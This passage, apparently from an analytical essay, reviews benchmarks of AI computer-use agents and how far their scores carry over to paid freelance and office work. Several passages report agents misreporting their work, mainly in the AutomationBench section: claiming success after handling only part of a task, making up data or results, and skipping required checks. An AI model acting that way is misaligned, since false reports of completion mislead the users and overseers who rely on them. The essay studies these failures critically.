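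When OpenAI released Universe, Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that AI's new "strategic battleground" would be environments and computation instead of fixed datasets. The scale of the Qwen team's work fits that prediction, since the team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors just to run its simulated computers.

### A small model near the top

If practice matters more than size, a small model with enough practice should come close to the best general models. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) describes such a model, with 27 billion parameters, released on 26 August. It scored 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified and had a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0. Kimi K3, a general model with about a trillion parameters, scored 84.8% and 58.3% on the same two measures. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than both on OSWorld 2.0, at 70.6%.

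n2 can use code and the command line as well as the screen, so its 85.3% isn't directly comparable with the 86.0% that Claude Fable 5 got from screenshots alone. It also needs a lot of steps. On Yutori's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, its partial score is 45.5% with 150 steps and 62.0% with 300.

Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model from H Company, is a cleaner example because it had access only to the screen. It scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, when the best Claude model on the same screen-only leaderboard had 72.1%.

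Yutori trained n2 on demonstrations and then by trial and reward. In two months, the company generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications. It also ran agents on those tasks to find checkers that accepted bad work or rejected good work. Yutori says "access alone is not enough", because a model must also decide which interface to use at each step. With all its interfaces available, n2 scored 82.6% on MyPCBench, the test on which adding a command line had lowered the Qwen models' scores.

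Yutori doesn't name n2's base model or say how that model scored before training. The interface also changed between versions of Navigator. The first version used a mouse and keyboard in a browser, and n1.5 added code that acts directly on the page (Yutori, *Introducing Navigator n1.5*, 2026).

Even so, n2 and Holo3 make it hard to argue that high scores on these tests require the general knowledge of the very largest models. A small model can come close to such scores with enough practice. The scores can't show whether it learned to use computers in general or mainly the kinds of program it practised on.

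### Programs the model has never seen

To test this, Jin, Wang and colleagues (*SoftwareGym*, 2026) had AI agents write 182 new desktop programs, including spreadsheets, mail programs and image editors with unfamiliar layouts. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on recordings of work in these programs, a second on the same number of recordings from OSWorld's real programs, and a third on both sets.

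The table shows the share of tasks each copy solved in at least one of three attempts. The OSWorld test used 244 tasks, and the test on the new programs used 120.

| Training | OSWorld's programs | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's programs | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| New programs | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.5% |

Practising on the new programs raised the OSWorld score by 15.6 points, about three quarters of the gain from practising on OSWorld's own programs. Practising on OSWorld's programs raised the score on the new programs by 7.5 points, about half the 14.2 points gained by practising on the new programs themselves, although 7.5 points is only nine tasks.

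How much the training carried over depended on the program. In GIMP, the image editor, the untrained model solved 14 of 26 tasks. The OSWorld copy and the new-programs copy each solved 22, even though the new-programs copy had never practised on GIMP. In LibreOffice Calc, practice on the new programs raised the number solved only from 13 to 15 of 47, while practice on OSWorld's programs raised it to 21. Spreadsheet tasks seem to require more knowledge of the particular program, or at least practice that the invented spreadsheets didn't provide.

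Jin and colleagues trained only the language part of the model and left its image encoder unchanged, so the gains didn't come from a better encoding of the screen. The model may still have learned to make better use of the encoder's output.

They also tested models from other developers on the new programs. GPT-5.4 scored about the same on OSWorld (73.8%) and the new programs (74.2%), and Kimi K2.5's score barely changed. The score of EvoCUA-32B, which Meituan trained for computer use, fell from 67.6% to 35.0%.

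Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model of the same size, also scored much lower on the new programs, falling from 44.3% on OSWorld to 10.8%. EvoCUA's fall therefore doesn't prove that it had learned little beyond OSWorld's programs. EvoCUA led Qwen3-VL-32B by about 23 points on OSWorld and 24 points on the new programs. If EvoCUA started from that model, its extra skill carried over almost completely.

However, EvoCUA may have started from a different version of Qwen3-VL. Among the larger Qwen3-VL models, the version trained to reason at length beats the ordinary one by 9 points on OSWorld and 20 on the new programs. If EvoCUA started from a similar reasoning version, much less of its gain would have carried over to the new programs. A drop in score from one test to another doesn't show how specific a skill is to the first test unless the base model's scores on both are known.

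The results for GPT-5.4 also need some caution, because GPT-5.5 designed and wrote the new programs and may have produced interfaces that suit OpenAI's models. The test puts unfamiliar buttons and layouts on familiar kinds of software, such as mail programs, and doesn't cover the unwritten company rules that Su thought agents would struggle with.

### Whether the broad claim can still fail

The evidence here counts against the narrow access claim. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a great deal of general knowledge and could use a screen and mouse, but it failed 95% of OSWorld's tasks. Training the model to copy demonstrations appears to have raised its score ninefold without any change to the interface.

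Under the broad claim, such training releases ability that the model already has. The Qwen team's choice of practice tasks gives this some support, because the team used only tasks that the model had solved at least once in eight trials. Trial and reward therefore mostly turned occasional successes into regular ones.

Other parts of the training seem to have done more than make existing successes reliable. The demonstrations came from people and other models, and the team collected many of them for tasks that its own model couldn't do. Yutori reports that an experimental method in which the model learns from itself worked especially well on tasks the model had never solved. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained on new programs averaged 46.8% on OSWorld in a single attempt, including some partial credit, while the untrained model solved only 41.4% of the tasks even with three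 attempts at each.

Advocates can test the broad claim that interface access releases general capability by keeping the base model fixed, setting a limit on training in advance, and testing the agent on programs excluded from training. If the agent improves only on the programs it practised, the claim is wrong.

Jin and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, and its results mostly support the broad claim. One training pass through about 49,000 examples improved a small model on programs it hadn't practised on, with Calc as a partial exception. But the model still failed all three attempts at 43% of the OSWorld tasks. The systems that score above 80% and disclose their methods used far more training than the "small amount of RL" that Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024. There is therefore still no example of success within his limit, and the claim can't be proved wrong unless it sets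 some limit on training.

Alibaba and Yutori could provide better evidence by testing Qwen-CUA and n2, along with their base models, on Jin and colleagues' new programs. If the trained models kept most of their OSWorld gain over the base models, large-scale practice would have produced a general skill. If they lost most of it, companies could expect to need more training for each unfamiliar program.

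## How far success on a screen carries over to paid work

Practice with many programs can make a model good at using software. The access claim implies that an agent that can use any program should also be able to do the jobs people use programs for, but an agent can be much better at the first than the second. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Artificial Analysis' short Office tasks using only the screen. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard page that lists results for several tests, shows an Astra model leading MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, but passing only 15.8% of the 101 tasks. That model ran in Codex, so it could also write code, and poor access is unlikely to explain most of its failures.

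### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200.

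The agent gets the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, and a half-finished project gets no credit.

In October 2025 the best agent, the commercial product Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic lists its November model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The published rates all fit whole numbers of projects out of 240, so Manus completed 6, Fable 5 completed 38 and Fable 5.2 completed 99. Chance can't explain the rise to 41.3%, since the margin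 of error on that figure is about 6 points either way.

Better test conditions may explain some of the improvement. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. GPT-5.5 still scored only 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%. Fable 5 did much better, but it had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

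Evaluators' judgments may also become less certain as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often. Nearly all the work in 2025 was easy to reject. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall once agents produced more complex work, and a model that succeeds 41% of the time presumably produces a lot of work that is hard to judge.

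### Why clients would have refused the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments on roughly 400 pieces of work from the 2025 agents by type of fault. Of these pieces, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies. Some had several faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

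By July 2026 some of the faults were harder to spot. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture it had made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model with no surface textures.

The fake picture also shows why people still have to do the judging. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it from several sides. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. The center thinks the judge failed because it is also a computer-use agent and has the same weaknesses.

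### How much of the work needs a screen

On these projects, agents seem to need a screen more for looking at the work than for doing it. An agent can build a 3D model by writing a script, as in the earlier FreeCAD example, but it has to see the result to know whether a client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that couldn't check and fix their work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking the work means looking at it and trying it out.

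They also ran GPT-5 with each interface. It completed 1.7% of the projects from a command line and 0.8% with a screen and mouse, and they concluded that models couldn't yet take full advantage of a screen. But the difference is only four projects against two, which is very weak evidence. The July results don't settle the question either, because the screen, the critic and the larger budgets were all introduced together. Running Fable 5.2 with and without the screen, and keeping everything else the same, would show how much of its 41.3% depends on the screen.

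*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) gives a firmer estimate for a different set of jobs. More than 250 experts contributed past projects, many of which had taken days or weeks, and the team turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks. The agents could use a shell as well as a mouse, keyboard and screenshots, but they did most of the graphical work with scripts.

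In at least one case, scripts were a poor substitute for looking at the images. An agent was given nine chest X-rays on which two radiology readers had each drawn a box around a suspected area of collapsed lung. It had to open every X-ray in a viewer and choose the better box. Although it had the viewer and could take screenshots, it looked closely at only a few X-rays and decided the rest from the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. It handed in all three files in the right format and scored 0.33.

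### What goes wrong in expert work

The best agent in June 2026, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. To find out why agents failed, Sun and colleagues had AI models classify Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Gap in specialist knowledge | 25% |
| Stopped early or left out required files | 17% |
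| Wrong output format | 10% |
| Bug in the agent's code or calculations | 8% |
| Made-up data or results | 6% |
| Failure of the graphical interface | 4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowledge of the field. Their own categories don't quite support this, because they define "wrong strategy" failures as ones that ignorance of the field doesn't explain, and knowledge gaps then account for a quarter of all failures. The labels may also be unreliable, because a model assigned them from another model's summaries.

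The 4% for the interface may also understate the trouble agents have with it. An agent that avoids graphical programs can't fail at using them, and the definition covers faults in the tools, so the model's own misplaced clicks may be under other headings. But if the interface were the main obstacle, agents with a shell and a full desktop should have done much better than 24%.

Scores have risen since June. Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 of the test with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. Version 1.1 has 122 tasks, down from 147 in the archived first version, and seems to be easier. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on the first version, 5 and 8 points below their scores on version 1.1. Opus 5.5's 38.2% is therefore the fairer comparison with June's 24.0%.

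### Office work with no screen at all

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives agents APIs instead of a screen. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications, and they based the tasks on workflows that Zapier's customers had found hard to automate. In a simulation of 47 business applications, the agent has to search for the right API functions, call them, and leave the correct data in every application. A script checks the final state and gives no partial credit.

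In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename whichever has lower priority, and post a summary on Slack with both ID numbers. It should also check the inbox, in case an email has overridden the policy.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in April 2026, at 9.9%. In Anthropic's November table, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%.

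The agents failed in April as the sceptics had predicted, and their low scores can't have come from bad clicking or misread screenshots. The agent often searched for a record in the obvious place, didn't find it, and made an assumption. Given twelve emails to deal with, it might handle only some and report that it had finished. Between 72% and 91% of the leading models' failures ended with the agent declaring success.

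Simplifying the interface helped a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% with the ordinary APIs, 12.8% with Zapier's simpler tools, and 14.3% when given only the tools the task required. Better models have since raised scores by about 40 points.

Shepard and Salimans also wrote hints to check that the tasks were possible. The hints named the functions to call and gave clues about what to enter, but not the actual values. Even small models such as Claude Haiku scored around 80% to 100% with the hints, while Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% without them. The small models could evidently carry out the steps but could not work out which steps the job required, and working that out is a large part of what a company pays an office worker to do.

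The absolute scores depend on how Shepard and Salimans chose the tasks. They made tasks harder when models solved them too easily, for example by adding records with misleading names. On a separate set of simple workflows with clear instructions, Haiku scored 97%. So a score of 50% doesn't mean an agent would fail half of an ordinary company's workflows.

### Whether computer-use scores follow general ability

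Scores on computer use and paid work have risen together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% on the repaired OSWorld and 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index, while Fable 5 scored 86.0% and 15.8%. But scores on most AI benchmarks rise as models improve, so this alone doesn't show a close connection. Models from about the same time make a better comparison. The table uses Anthropic's November figures. FrontierCode is a programming test.

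| Model | OSWorld 2.1 (partial) | FrontierCode 2.0 | AutomationBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 49.1% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 41.1% | 53.9% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 42.8% | 41.4% | 20.8% |

Fable 5.2 is only 2 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on OSWorld, the computer-use test, but completes nearly twice as many freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Astra has the lowest computer-use score but beats Fable 5.1 on the other three tests. Across the five models, AutomationBench scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with programming scores and 0.2 with computer-use scores. For the four models with a Remote Labor Index score, both correlations are about 0.7. These correlations are very rough because there are so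 few models, and the OSWorld scores are too close together to separate the models well.

The table suggests that computer-use skill no longer limits the best models much in paid work. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the OSWorld score rose by 6 points, while FrontierCode rose by 17, AutomationBench by 20 and the Remote Labor Index by 23, so something broader than computer use must have improved.

A high score on a general index doesn't guarantee good work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index and also tests models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the top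 two on Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

How long a job takes people is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On OSWorld 2.0, agents did worse on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as the professionals' hours increased. It attributes this to the large differences between kinds of work. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. The formula pⁿ is little help here, because we can't work out how many steps the agent needs from the hours a professional takes.

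### Agents on sale, and what they cost

Several agents in these tests are products anyone can buy. In October 2025, ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, completed three projects in the Remote Labor Index, or 1.3%. The first version of Manus completed six projects, and a later version completed seven. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork completed ten.

Attempts are now fairly cheap. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 took 75 minutes and cost about $9 per task, or about $24 per task passed. GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2% of the tasks, at about $7 per task passed. The experts behind these tasks had often needed days to complete them.

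Agents and professionals are closer in cost on freelance projects. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, more than the professionals' average price of $633. It usually spent less, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects wouldn't reach it. At Fable 5.2's success rate, spending the full limit on every project would cost about $360 per accepted project.

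The client also has to check which results are good. Trained evaluators needed 11 minutes on average, even with the professional's version beside them. A client who hires an agent has no such version to compare, and the agent will often report success whether or not it succeeded.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes freelance demand shifting in response to AI rather than simply shrinking, with larger budgets for AI-related projects. Clients may be paying people to work with AI, so the study doesn't show how many jobs agents complete alone.

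### Logins, CAPTCHAs and missing permissions

Some failures have nothing to do with ability. An agent can't file an expense claim without an account on the expense system, however well it reads receipts. Some sites also block automated visitors or use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out. Dong and colleagues' audit included one run that was blocked in this way. That failure shouldn't count against the model, because the agent lacked access.

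OpenAI designed Operator to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. A more capable model might solve a CAPTCHA, but it still wouldn't have permission to enter the site. Handing back control keeps a person in charge of the password, but that person has to stay nearby, which removes some of the benefit of delegating the job.

Most benchmarks leave these barriers out. AutomationBench doesn't simulate logins. XLANG Lab built its own copies of websites for OSWorld 2.0, and Agents' Last Exam supplies computers with professional software already installed. The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that require talking to the client. This makes the tests fairer to models, but an agent with the same ability would complete less work in a company that hadn't given it accounts.

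The narrow access claim is true here. Companies give new employees an account, a software licence and someone to ask for permission, and an agent given the same things could use ability it already has. The obstacles are mostly administrative and security-related, because the company must decide what an agent may see, spend and send.

The model should still be judged on what it does when it is denied access. If it tells the user that it can't open the purchasing system, the company can fix the problem. But a model that guesses the missing figures and reports the order as complete has made the same mistake as the agents in AutomationBench, which didn't have to get past a login. A fair record of deployed agents would therefore count blocked jobs separately and include how often the agent reported being blocked.
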